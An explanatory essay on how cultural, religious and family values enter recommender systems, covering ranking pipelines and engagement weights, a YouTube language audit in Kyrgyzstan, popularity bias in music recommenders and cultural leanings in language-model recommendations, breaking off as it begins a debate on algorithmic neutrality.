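# Whose Values Should a Recommender System Reflect? Culture, Religion and Family in Algorithmic Recommendation

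## How do values get into a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, books or posts, for a particular person. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, using what it has recorded about that person and the service's other users. Recommenders choose what appears on the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, in the feeds of Instagram and X, and under "you may also like" in online bookshops. No recommender can show a person everything, so each needs a rule for what to show first, and any such rule favours some ideas of what is worth a person's time over others.

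Parents may want to pass on a language, a faith or a way of life, while software that a company built in another country picks their young child's next cartoon. Whether the software's choices support or undermine the parents' efforts depends on a series of fairly technical decisions, and it helps to understand those decisions before arguing about who should make them.

### From catalogue to screen

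*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2024 survey by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, including staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, describes a design that most large recommenders share. The system starts with a catalogue, which a broadcaster fills with its own programmes, a music service with tracks from publishers, and a social network with whatever its users post. Moderators and software then remove what breaks the platform's rules. When a person opens the app, a fast, rough procedure cuts the catalogue, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model predicts whether the person will click, finish, share or hide each candidate. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, often including other signals such as the credibility of the source, and sorts the candidates by their totals. Many systems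 then re-rank the top of the list, comparing the items with one another so that, for instance, a single topic does not fill the screen.

Engineers call the behaviour they predict "engagement". The survey defines it as behaviour during ordinary use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation is an assumption and may not hold.

The feed on X, formerly Twitter, follows this plan closely. Candidate posts come from the accounts a user follows and from a search of everyone else's posts. According to the notes X publishes with its code, a single model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reports that a likely "like" raises a post's score and a likely block lowers it.

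The usual way to make such predictions is collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who liked the same things in the past will continue to do so. In its simplest form, the system finds the users whose histories most resemble a given child's and suggests what they watched and she has not. A more compact form gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. It predicts a score by multiplying the user's list by the item's list, entry by entry, and adding the products. The system adjusts the numbers until these scores reproduce the recorded clicks or ratings. A child with the numbers (0.8, 0.1) and a video with (0.5, 0.2) get a predicted score of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42. The numbers have no preset meaning, and the system needs no description of the video. However, the method has no data to use for a new user or a new item, and very little where two people's histories hardly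 overlap, as Doting (2026) explains in *On the Same Page?*, a master's thesis at Delft on book recommenders.

Language models have changed how values get into recommender systems, though the change on X is smaller than it sounds. X's earlier ranking relied on hand-written rules. In January 2026, X replaced them with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, built on the Grok language model, according to the trade site PPC Land. The new model predicts a user's actions from their past ones, so it still learns from engagement. Other recommenders use a language model to read the items themselves. Such a model can assess a film that nobody has watched yet from its synopsis, and it can take a request in ordinary words, such as "a story my grandmother would have known". It draws on associations from its training text as well as on clicks, so the people who wrote and selected that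 text have some influence on the recommendations.

### A cartoon and a folk tale

A children's video app might have two candidates for the top of the screen, a prank cartoon and a folk tale. Its model predicts that a particular child will click the cartoon with probability 0.30 and, if the child clicks, finish it with probability 0.60. For the folk tale, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.50. The app scores each video by adding its two probabilities. Someone at the company then adds a bonus of 0.30 to the score of any video that expresses tradition.

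| | Click | Finish | Sum | Sum with the tradition bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank cartoon | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Folk tale | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Any bonus above 0.20 would move the folk tale ahead of the cartoon, as this one does. Changing the weights on clicking and finishing would not, because the cartoon scores higher on both and so ranks first under any positive weighting. The folk tale can rank first only if the score includes something other than engagement.

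The version without the bonus also reflects a value judgment. Choosing the size of the bonus means deciding how much predicted clicking and finishing tradition is worth, whether the bonus is 0.30 or zero. Someone who leaves it at zero has decided that tradition is worth none, perhaps without noticing that there was a decision to make.

### Where someone's values enter

Values also enter at other stages, though the bonus is the easiest place to see it. The first is the catalogue, since no bonus can lift a folk tale if nobody has licensed it or dubbed it into the family's language. Nor can a bonus lift a tale that the rough first cut leaves off the shortlist or that the moderation rules exclude. The code that X released in August 2026 includes its system for filtering problematic posts, as Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub*, and somebody had to decide which posts count as problematic.

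Values also enter, less obviously, through data on users' behaviour. The 0.20 for the folk tale is a guess based on what other children did, and if few of them grew up with such tales, it may be a poor guess for a child who did. (How far real systems lean towards particular cultures is an empirical question with its own literature.) The same behaviour can also mean different things in different people. Stray and colleagues give the example of older users who read more slowly. A system that treats time on the page as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

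Doting tested whether values get in this way without anyone putting them there. The thesis counted the words in Goodreads users' book reviews that a published dictionary links to one of ten values, then did the same for the descriptions of the books that four standard recommenders suggested to those users. None of the recommenders had any information about values. The average rank correlation between a user's ordering of the ten values and the ordering in the recommended books was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Leaving ties aside, about 28 of the 45 possible pairs of values were in the same order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. The link is weak, and part of it may have nothing to do with the individual reader, since some value words probably appear in almost any English review or blurb.

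Someone also has to decide which items express tradition before the app can apply a bonus for it. Suppose the app multiplies the bonus by a value label between 0 and 1. If the folk tale scores 1, it gets the full bonus and ranks above the cartoon. If a rater who has never heard the story gives it 0.5, the bonus shrinks to 0.15 and the cartoon stays ahead, 0.90 to 0.85. Platforms often pay people to label items and train a model to imitate their ratings. Stray and colleagues warn that such ratings can be noisy and that they depend on how a company picks its raters. Sweden's public broadcaster instead asks its own editors to rate each story for importance and public service value. These ratings still depend on the judgement of the people who make them, but the editors have a professional code.

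The weights a company chooses for outcomes such as likes and replies are its most open statement of what it wants. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a post's link counts for 40 times as much as a like. Since the weight multiplies a predicted probability, a 0.1 per cent chance that someone copies the link adds as much to the score as a 4 per cent chance of a like. Three years earlier the platform, then called Twitter, favoured conversation. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, so one reply equalled 54 likes. Platforms adjust these weights often, as an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time.

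Values also enter through the default, which is what the system shows a person who has stated no preference. The default has a large influence because most users leave a recommender's controls alone, and many do not know the controls exist, as Stray and colleagues report. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, switching on the algorithmic feed may have moved their political opinions in a conservative direction, and the effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). If this holds more widely, opting out of a default later does not undo its effects.

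### Values, preferences, norms and moral frameworks

Recommender researchers mostly use "value" to mean something that a person or group considers important in life. Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, adds that values are beliefs tied to emotion, that they refer to goals that motivate people to act, and that they hold across situations. A preference is more specific to a situation, such as a tired child's preference for a cartoon on a Tuesday evening. Behaviour does not reliably reveal even the preferences that people stand by. For example, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues noted in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) that many people say they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect.

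A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, such as not using screens on the Sabbath. A moral framework is a connected set of values, duties and prohibitions, religious or secular, that people use to judge what is good or permitted.

Two devout families may both rank tradition near the top and still disagree about the folk tale, because one regards stories of spirits and spells as its heritage and the other's faith forbids them. The tradition bonus pleases the first family and offends the second. A weighted sum also cannot reliably enforce a prohibition, because a high enough chance of a click can outweigh the penalty unless the penalty is so large that it amounts to a ban. A family that forbids such stories wants the filter at the start of the pipeline to remove them, since a lower ranking could still leave them on the list. A system that offers only bonuses does not give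 families that option.

### The Schwartz values

Researchers need a list of values to score an item for tradition or to ask a parent how much tradition matters. The list they use most comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from January 2026, found his model in 34 articles, filial piety in 13, and moral foundations, a rival scheme, in 10.

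Schwartz began in 1992 with ten values. He argued that basic values grow out of three requirements that people everywhere face: meeting the body's needs, coordinating with others, and securing the survival and welfare of their groups. The ten include tradition, which is respect for and acceptance of the customs and ideas that a culture or religion provides, and hedonism, which is pleasure for oneself.

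His central claim is that the values form a circle, in which neighbours express compatible motives and values on opposite sides conflict. The evidence comes from questionnaires that ask many people how much each of several dozen values matters to them. Researchers then use a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to draw a map on which items that people rate alike lie close together. If the theory is right, the values should form a circle on the map, in the predicted order.

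Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, went back to such maps from 344 samples in 83 countries and asked where the ten values should split further. Power came apart into dominance over people, control of resources, and face, meaning the protection of one's public image. Stimulation stayed whole, although its definition mentions excitement, novelty and challenge, because those items sat close together on the maps. The result was a list of 19. The team tried it out with a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries. The statistics could tell the 19 apart and largely confirmed their order around the circle. Schwartz compares the circle to the spectrum of colours, which people can cut into more or fewer named parts, so a researcher may work with 19 values, with ten, or with four broad groups. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being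 Among Emerging Adults*, a study that used the Polish questionnaire, sorts the 19 into the four groups like this:

| Broad group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Tradition, humility, conformity to rules, conformity between persons, personal security, societal security | Openness to change |
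| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, tolerance, protecting nature | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, control of resources, face | Self-transcendence |

According to *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the current questionnaire describes a fictitious person in 57 short statements, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble her. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers who want to measure priorities subtract each person's average rating from their rating for each value. A parent who averages 4.5 and gives tradition 5.5 scores +1.0 on tradition. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch gave the questionnaire to 53,472 people in 32 languages and found that it measured 15 of the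 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

The circle describes people's priorities, and stories may not follow the same pattern. The cartoon and the folk tale seem to fit the circle, and Schwartz (2022) writes that conflict between tradition and hedonism is close to universal. But a tale about a trickster who outwits his elders can be both full of mischief and thoroughly traditional, and a labelling scheme that treated the two as opposites would mislabel it.

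### How values reached recommender research

People were asking whose values a technology serves before today's feeds existed. Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing an approach called value-sensitive design in the 1990s. Designers who follow it identify everyone a system affects, find out what those people consider important, and use the answers when they build the system.

The companies that ran recommenders followed a less orderly process, which Stray, Vendrov and colleagues reconstructed in 2021. Clickbait was an early case. Systems that ranked by predicted clicks rewarded lurid headlines, so Yahoo and Facebook began to measure how long people stayed on a page. Such hand-designed measures proved too crude, and Facebook and the news app Flipboard went on to train classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues found the same sequence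 in case after case. Designers notice a problem and name it, collect labelled examples, train a model to imitate the labels, and use the model to change what the system shows. They can apply the model while training the recommender, deciding which updates to launch, or reranking items as people use the service.

The method worked for a range of problems. Its weakness is the first step, because designers fix the problems they notice, which tend to be ones that affect them and their friends. Stray and colleagues conclude that the practice favors the designers' own moral and ethical views. A team in California that has never tried to raise a child in a minority language is unlikely to build a classifier for it.

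In the larger survey, first released as a preprint in 2022, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) applied value-sensitive design to recommender systems. They explained that they wrote about values rather than harms because avoiding what is bad requires some idea of what is good. A rule against false news, for example, does not determine which true stories a news recommender should pick. They merged four existing lists of values and took the result to a workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society. Almost all the participants worked in the United States. The organisers had expected this, so they drew on African philosophical traditions and the feminist ethic of care to compensate.

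The final list has about thirty entries, including privacy and awe. Tradition and history share one, and religion has none. The published version adds that tradition and duty had not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms at the workshop or in the literature, and that their importance varies considerably between cultures.

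## Whose culture and values do current recommenders favour?

People who say that recommenders favour some cultures over others may mean that a system shows too little of a culture's material, or too little that expresses the culture's values. They may also mean that watching what it shows changes people, so that children end up speaking another language or living by other norms. Evidence for one of these three claims is not evidence for the others. The YouTube videos that Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) collected for *Empire Amplifier* included Soviet-era cartoons with a Kyrgyz voice-over. A Kyrgyz child who watches one hears her family's language in a story whose plot and moral her family had no part in choosing.

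Most studies count languages or countries of origin, because these are easier to label than values. Researchers still need a benchmark to judge whether a language or country is recommended too little. They can compare recommendations with what users already watch, the languages spoken locally, or what the catalogue holds, and a system can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

### YouTube in Kyrgyzstan

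The fullest evidence on children comes from Kyrgyzstan, a Central Asian country that left the Soviet Union in 1991 and still has Russian as an official language. In the capital, Bishkek, most adults think a child needs Russian to succeed. Many also fear that a child who loses Kyrgyz will lose the customs that go with it. One woman told the researchers about a neighbour whose children had all moved to the United States. When he died, they did not read the Quran at his grave, and they could not divide the horse meat properly at the funeral dinner.

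Members of the team had earlier spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, who had 46 children aged from nine months to 16 years. They sat in on meals, homework and screen time and made more than 100 hours of recordings. Of the 74 videos they saw children watch, 70 were in Russian, one was in English and three had only music. Parents blamed YouTube, and their attempts to change what it showed rarely worked. One family blocked popular Russian bloggers to try to get more Kyrgyz videos, but the children switched to watching almost entirely in English. The team found the families through personal contacts, so the families may not be typical.

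The fieldwork could not show whether YouTube steered the children towards Russian or gave them what they asked for. To find out, the team ran an audit, which tests a system from outside by varying the inputs and recording the resulting recommendations. They wrote programs that opened YouTube in a browser set to Kyrgyz, on computers inside Kyrgyzstan, and then searched, watched and clicked as a person might. Each simulated user ran only once, so that no history carried over to the next. The programs collected 10,741 different videos. Available software could not identify spoken Kyrgyz, so students at a university in Bishkek labelled the languages in every video by hand. Two students labelled each video, and a third resolved any disagreements.

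In the first experiment, the programs recorded the top six videos on the home page of a user with no history. They ran 464 trials, half in Bishkek and half in Kochkor, a village in a region where 0.06 per cent of people are native Russian speakers. In Bishkek, Kyrgyz and Russian videos were equally likely to appear. In Kochkor, Russian came slightly ahead, by a margin that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the team detected no difference between the two places. Whether this counts as bias depends on the benchmark, because an even split looks reasonable in a bilingual capital but very odd in a village where hardly anyone speaks Russian at home.

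The team then tested search, using 144 popular terms from Google Trends, 59 linked to children's interests and 85 to adults'. They ran each term as people had typed it, in Kyrgyz and in Russian, and recorded the top ten results. People had typed 71 per cent of the children's terms in Russian, against 31 per cent of the adults', so children's searches as typed predictably returned mostly Russian videos. But the gap between children and adults remained when the team balanced the languages. The odds of a Russian result (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 1.5 times as high for children's terms as for adults', and the odds of a Kyrgyz result were only 0.12 times as high.

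Searches in unmistakable Kyrgyz returned mostly Kyrgyz videos. But many names that children search for, such as Minecraft and Harry Potter, look the same in Kyrgyz and Russian. For words like these, the odds of a Russian result were 4.8 times the odds of a Kyrgyz one. Kyrgyz also has three letters that Russian lacks, and each needs a long press on a phone keyboard, so people often type the nearest Russian letter instead. In a test of 25 terms, this substitution removed an average of one Kyrgyz video from the top ten and added about one Russian video.

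The last experiment matters most to parents trying to address the problem. Each simulated user first watched ten Kyrgyz or Russian videos, made for either children or adults, to give YouTube a strong hint about the user. It then took eight browsing steps, choosing a recommendation or returning to the home page, while the program recorded the top six suggestions at every step. The team analysed between 41 and 47 trials of each type.

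At the first step, YouTube recommended more Kyrgyz videos than any other kind to simulated children who had watched Kyrgyz cartoons. By the eighth step, the odds of an English recommendation were 1.75 times the odds of a Kyrgyz one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.14 to 2.69), and wordless videos had also overtaken Kyrgyz ones. Simulated children who had watched Russian cartoons kept getting mostly Russian videos. Simulated adults who had watched Kyrgyz videos kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones through all eight steps, so YouTube can keep recommending Kyrgyz videos.

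Escher and colleagues present these findings as an American platform spreading Russia's influence in a former colony. The search results fit that reading well, but the browsing results fit it less well, because the videos that clearly overtook the Kyrgyz cartoons were in English or wordless.

YouTube seems to have plenty of Kyrgyz children's videos to recommend. The team checked two channels that parents often named, one from a state broadcaster and one from UNICEF, and found more than 1,300 hours of children's programmes, enough for an hour a day for almost four years. Such institutional channels supplied only a fifth of the Kyrgyz children's videos in the audit. The researchers add that if supply determined what YouTube recommends, English would dominate, since it is the most common language of uploads.

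The count of hours shows that YouTube need not run out of Kyrgyz videos, but relative supply could still influence what it recommends. A recommender with plenty of Kyrgyz videos may still draw more often on a much larger stock in another language, and English did overtake Kyrgyz in the browsing experiment. Escher and colleagues accept that the cause may turn out to be the share of videos in each language, or their popularity, but they think a technical explanation would not justify the result.

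The audit also led the researchers to advise families to share devices instead of buying each child a phone. Many families in the fieldwork shared phones and televisions, so the team simulated a parent who watches ten Kyrgyz videos and then hands the device to a child, who watches ten children's videos. When the child's videos were also Kyrgyz, Kyrgyz stayed ahead of both Russian and English through all eight steps. Even simulated children who watched Russian cartoons got more Kyrgyz suggestions on a device shared with such a parent than on a device of their own. Many of the extra suggestions were Kyrgyz films, and the simulation cannot show whether a real child would choose one over a Russian cartoon further down the screen.

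The team tried to repeat the Kyrgyz audit in Haiti, Ukraine and Algeria. They expected YouTube to push French in Algeria, a former French colony, but it most often recommended recitation of the Quran. They concluded that they could not interpret the results without knowing more about local concerns. Although the replication failed, the Algerian result shows that an American platform's defaults need not lean secular or towards the former colonial power. The most likely explanation is that many Algerians use YouTube to listen to scripture and the recommendations reflect that.

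The audit is good evidence that YouTube under-represents the Kyrgyz language in what it offers children in Kyrgyzstan. The students also labelled the apparent ethnicity of the people on screen, and found that only 2.7 per cent of the 4,424 Russian-language videos featured ethnic Kyrgyz. The audit provides little evidence about values, because the students did not label what the videos conveyed about obedience, faith or success.

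### How majority habits crowd out small cultures

YouTube's recommender can favour majority-language videos over Kyrgyz ones without anyone at the company being prejudiced against Kyrgyz. Suppose that 1,000 children watch the same wordless cartoon. 950 of them speak the majority language at home, and 60 per cent of that group go on to a prank video in that language. The other 50 speak a minority language, and 80 per cent of them go on to a folk tale. The system therefore records 570 children moving from the cartoon to the prank and 40 moving to the folk tale. If its only data on a new child is that she watched the cartoon, it will suggest the prank, even if she belongs to the group that mostly prefers the tale.

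A system that uses longer viewing histories can do better, because children from the minority will have watched other things in common, but how much better depends on how distinctive their histories are. If they also watch a lot in the majority language, partly because the system keeps offering it, their histories look more like everyone else's. In the next round of training, the system then uses each video they accept as evidence of what such children like. Systems are also usually trained to reduce average error, so a small improvement for each of the 950 majority children counts 19 times as much as the same improvement for each of the 50 minority children.

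This could explain the contrast between children and adults in Kyrgyzstan. If adults who watch Kyrgyz films mostly go on to watch other Kyrgyz films, while children who watch Kyrgyz cartoons also watch Russian, English and wordless ones, a system that copied both habits would behave much as YouTube did. It would also explain why a parent's viewing history protects a child. Testing this conjecture would require YouTube's own viewing data.

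Researchers study the general pattern under the name of popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to show items that are already popular more than they should. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, a paper written largely at Amazon Music, find that the term has covered three different measurements:

- how popular the recommended items are overall
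- how far recommendations concentrate on a few items
- how much more popular a person's recommendations are than the things that person already chooses

A system could match every family's existing taste and still concentrate attention so heavily that a singer who performs in a language with few speakers cannot earn a living. Schirmer and colleagues list the marginalisation of minority cultures among the harms of popularity bias, but they cite earlier work for this and do not measure it.

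Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, measured how popularity bias disadvantages some users. He took 3,000 users from each of three services, for music, films and anime, and split them into thirds by how much they liked popular items. He ran two standard recommenders on each service, and the third with the least interest in popular items got the least accurate predictions in all six cases. On the film service, one recommender's predicted ratings were off by 0.80 points for this niche group and 0.72 for the most mainstream third, on a scale from one to five. The films it recommended to the niche group were on average 64 per cent more popular than the films those people had watched, compared with 20 per cent for the mainstream group.

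The gap in accuracy is consistent but small. Niche taste is also only a proxy for culture, since a fan of obscure American horror films may be placed in the same third of users as someone who watches films in a language with few speakers. The study supports the mechanism but does not show how strongly it affects any particular culture.

### Local music

Music allows a more direct test, because databases list where artists come from. The usual measure compares what people play with what a system recommends to them. If 20 per cent of the music Brazilians play is Brazilian, but Brazilian music makes up 25 per cent of their recommendations, the system has a bias of five percentage points in favour of local music.

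In 2022 Oleg Lesota and colleagues applied this measure to listening records from Last.fm, a website for music enthusiasts. They found that a neural-network recommender called NeuMF gave people less local music than they already played, while ItemKNN, an older method that looks for tracks similar to those a person has played, gave them more in most countries. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this result on the Last.fm data and repeated the test on records from Deezer, a streaming service that employs several of the researchers. The Deezer data covered 10,000 users each from France, Germany and Brazil. With the same method and the same source of country labels, both recommenders on average gave these users more local music than they played.

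Part of the explanation is who the users were. The 254 people from France in the Last.fm sample had favourites that included Portishead and Radiohead, whereas the top ten among Deezer's French users was mostly recent French rap and pop. Technical choices could also reverse the result. On the Last.fm data, NeuMF's bias in Germany went from negative to positive when the team trained it only on German users. On the Deezer data, NeuMF recommended too little local music to Germans when the team classified artists by the country where they mainly work, and too much when it used their country of origin. Between a quarter and two-thirds of plays had no country label, depending on the country and the source.

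In nearly every variation, Brazilians got the strongest push towards local music. Matrosova and colleagues suspect that this is because many Brazilians listen to little else. That fits the mechanism above, by which a recommender that follows its users' tastes favours local music where enough users clearly do.

Losses that build up over time may not show in a single round of recommendations, so *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 rounds with about 12,000 Last.fm users. In each round, the recommender offered every listener ten tracks, the simulated listener played one, and the system retrained with those plays added to its data. The table compares the recommendations after the last round with what the listeners had played at the start.

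| Recommender | Change in share of local music | Change in share of US music |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks for everyone | −47.5% | +15.6% |
| NeuMF (neural network) | −39.7% | +17.0% |
| MultiVAE (neural network) | −21.2% | +7.5% |
| BPR (a short list of numbers per user and track) | −6.6% | +3.5% |
| LightGCN (network of users and tracks) | −3.5%, not significant | +0.5%, not significant |
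| ItemKNN (similar tracks) | +0.4%, not significant | +4.8% |

Local music fell from 18 per cent of plays at the start to about 11 per cent under NeuMF, but stayed almost unchanged under LightGCN and ItemKNN. Maintaining its share did not require less accurate predictions, at least in the simulation, where ItemKNN's predictions were the most accurate at the outset and NeuMF's the least accurate of the five personalised methods. ItemKNN preserved the average across listeners, but it moved individual listeners further from their own mix of countries than any other personalised method did. When local music's share fell, much of that share went to music from countries other than the United States.

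These results show how a system can drift, but they should be read with some caution. The simulated listeners chose almost at random from the ten tracks, whereas real listeners skip songs they dislike. The records came from Last.fm and have the peculiarities that the Deezer comparison exposed. Lesota and colleagues also warn that an artist's country is a weak sign of culture. A dance track with English lyrics by the French DJ David Guetta counts as French, while a song in French by the Belgian singer Angèle does not.

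Italian artists kept their dominant position in Italy while streaming grew, according to Porcaro and Monaldi's *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025). The 21 Italian listeners they interviewed readily contrasted Italian music with a global English-language standard but had little idea how their phones' recommendations were produced. Italian artists' continued dominance does not show that recommenders helped them, but it is evidence against the view that recommenders inevitably overwhelm local culture. The same may not hold for small languages, which lack Italy's large music industry and tens of millions of listeners.

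### Language models as recommenders

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, that the associations a language model learns from its training text may push recommendations towards culturally dominant items.

In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model that Google lets anyone download. They gave it a list of 500 highly rated films and asked it to pick 20 for a user. They described the user in a word or two, or not at all, and averaged the results over five runs. They counted a film as Western if it came mainly from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand, so a Polish film was Western and a Brazilian one was not.

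| Description of the user | Share of Western films |
|---|---|
| "an African" | 96.0% |
| "an American" | 94.0% |
| "a Buddhist" | 93.3% |
| No description | 91.3% |
| "a Muslim" | 85.3% |
| "a Chinese" | 48.0% |
| "an Asian" | 45.3% |
| "a Japanese" | 22.0% |

The figure of 91.3 per cent is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the share of Western films among the original 500. If that share was about 90 per cent, a random draw would have produced much the same list. The imbalance would then come mostly from the catalogue, which the researchers built from ratings on IMDb, a film website.

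Comparisons between users avoid this problem, because everyone's films came from the same 500. The model found around 16 films from outside the West for the Japanese user, so it could have offered more of them to other users. Nationality sometimes changed the list a great deal, but religion hardly changed it, and the difference between a Muslim and a user with no description was about one film in a list of 20. The researchers call their result for "an African" anomalous.

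It is harder to say what the model should have done. A Muslim user may be a Londoner who wants the same thrillers as her neighbours, and a list full of Iranian dramas would then be a stereotype. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that different lists for different groups do not prove unfairness, because the groups may want different things. The experiment supports a claim about representation, that this model treats Western films as the default unless someone names a non-Western nationality. Andre and colleagues plausibly attribute this to training text that is mostly in English, but they have not tested this explanation.

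Gemma 3 is now an old model, and tests of newer ones have covered somewhat different questions, with mixed results. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 ordinary requests for advice to versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, on ten topics that included hotel chains, running shoes and weekend trips. The two American models strongly favoured American names. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which airlines had the best reputation for punctuality, it listed three US carriers and then two Japanese ones. The pattern held for different kinds of customer, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more balanced. Most of these topics have little to do with a family's moral outlook, but the results show that the lean is not limited to one small model or to films.

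*Where Should I Study?* (2025) examined university recommendations from three families of small models. Llama-3.1-8B did best, covering 48 per cent of the world's countries, while a version of Gemma covered 17.4 per cent. India scored zero for every model, despite its enormous university system.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) found that some language models favour critically acclaimed films over blockbusters, rather than simply repeating whatever is most popular online. The study asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which film they preferred in pairs drawn from a set of 200. The set included 80 critics' favourites that had not been big hits, 68 of them not in English, and 80 blockbusters that critics had passed over, 69 of them in English. When a pair contained one film from each group, GPT-5.4 chose the critics' favourite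 88 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 78 per cent of the time. Larger models favoured the critics' choices more than smaller models from the same company did.

The critics' favourites were also older and had higher ratings, so this does not show that the models favour foreign films as such. The rankings also changed when Jee and Shaw asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, so a model's stated preference is a poor guide to what it would recommend to a family. Critics' lists also reflect the taste of a cultural elite. A village comedy that three generations of a family love may be missing from both those lists and the worldwide hits.

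Some music services are trying language models that write a short description of a listener's taste, which the system then uses to recommend music. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, had three models write such profiles for 64 Deezer employees, who rated how well each profile described them. Ratings were higher when more of the tracks behind a profile came from the United States and lower when more of them were rap. The lower ratings for rap remained after the researchers accounted for each person's usual taste and age. Ratings did not clearly differ between people with mainstream and niche tastes, making this one of the few direct tests to find no penalty for niche taste. The sample was small and came from one company.

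### From countries to values

A film's country of origin does not show which values it expresses. An American film, for example, can be about duty to one's parents. Doting's study of book recommendations looked at values directly and found only a weak match between readers' values and their recommendations. Tests of engagement-ranked feeds find that they stress pleasure and novelty, but this concerns what the ranking rewards more than whose culture it draws on.

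The clearest evidence of a cultural lean in values comes from language models' advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined 840 responses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini to ten personal dilemmas, set in ten countries. It compared them with people's answers in those countries to the World Values Survey, an international poll. On average, the advice was more individualist than the population it was for. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points on the study's scale against an average of 0.76. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the population, and it fitted a traditional image of the country better than what Japanese people now report. The lean towards individualism was strongest on marriage and the roles of men and women, on which religious families tend to have firm views.

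Researchers disagree about how much of this bias is real and how much comes from the test. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) attributes the finding of "Western bias" less to training text than to the usual test, which plots a model's answers to ten survey questions in English on a two-dimensional map. One example is AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. The model refused to answer one question, and when the researchers filled the gap with a zero, it landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. If training text determined a model's position, the extra Arabic text should have moved AceGPT-7B towards the Arab countries.

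This criticism has less force against the study of dilemmas, which scored written advice in seven languages. But that study still relies on the large assumption that advice to one person is comparable to a nation's survey answers. Even if its result is right, it applies to a chatbot that someone asks about a marriage. It doesn't show that the same model would pick individualist cartoons from a catalogue, though that would be worth testing.

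### Does exposure change people?

The parents in Bishkek were sure that it does. Their children sang and quoted lines from Russian videos. Some pronounced Russian more like Muscovites than like their parents, and did not mix it with Kyrgyz as adults in the city do. The accent is the most persuasive detail in the fieldwork, because the children can hardly have learned it from their parents. They could have picked it up from Russian television or other media, but the researchers saw them spend their screen time on YouTube.

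Escher and colleagues argue that recommendations can actively erode Kyrgyz culture offline, but this claim is stronger than their evidence supports. Some middle-class parents in Bishkek speak mostly Russian to their children, and city people look down on those who speak only Kyrgyz. Either could turn a child towards Russian without YouTube's influence. YouTube's home page offered new users in Bishkek about as much Kyrgyz as Russian, yet nearly everything the children watched was in Russian. Their viewing histories may already have skewed their recommendations towards Russian, or they may have liked the Russian videos better, and a simulated user cannot show which. Parents in other countries describe similar experiences, and the causes are hard to separate there too.

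A randomised experiment could separate them. The study of X's feed was one such experiment, and switching on the algorithm may have shifted people's political opinions, but the study did not test effects on language or faith. A similar trial in Bishkek could give some families devices that already have a parent's Kyrgyz viewing history and other families new devices, then measure how much Kyrgyz the children speak a year later.

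## Can a recommender be neutral between moral and religious outlooks?

Executives of the largest platforms often say they take no side. Sundar Pichai told the US Congress in 2018 that Google delivers search results "in a neutral way", and Elon Musk said in 2022 that Twitter had to be politically neutral to deserve the public's trust. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) quotes both men and argues that neutrality is a false ideal. But there are better arguments for neutrality than a company's wish to avoid criticism.

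### The case for taking no side

People who have thought hard about how to live still disagree, and a company that distributes cartoons has no special insight into who is right. A mother who looks for Quran recitation and a father who looks for football each know their own families better than an engineer does. If the company gives each what they choose, neither has to live by the other's convictions or the engineer's. James Grimmelmann, a legal scholar whom Phillips-Brown quotes, calls telling users what they should see "a serious intrusion of personal autonomy".

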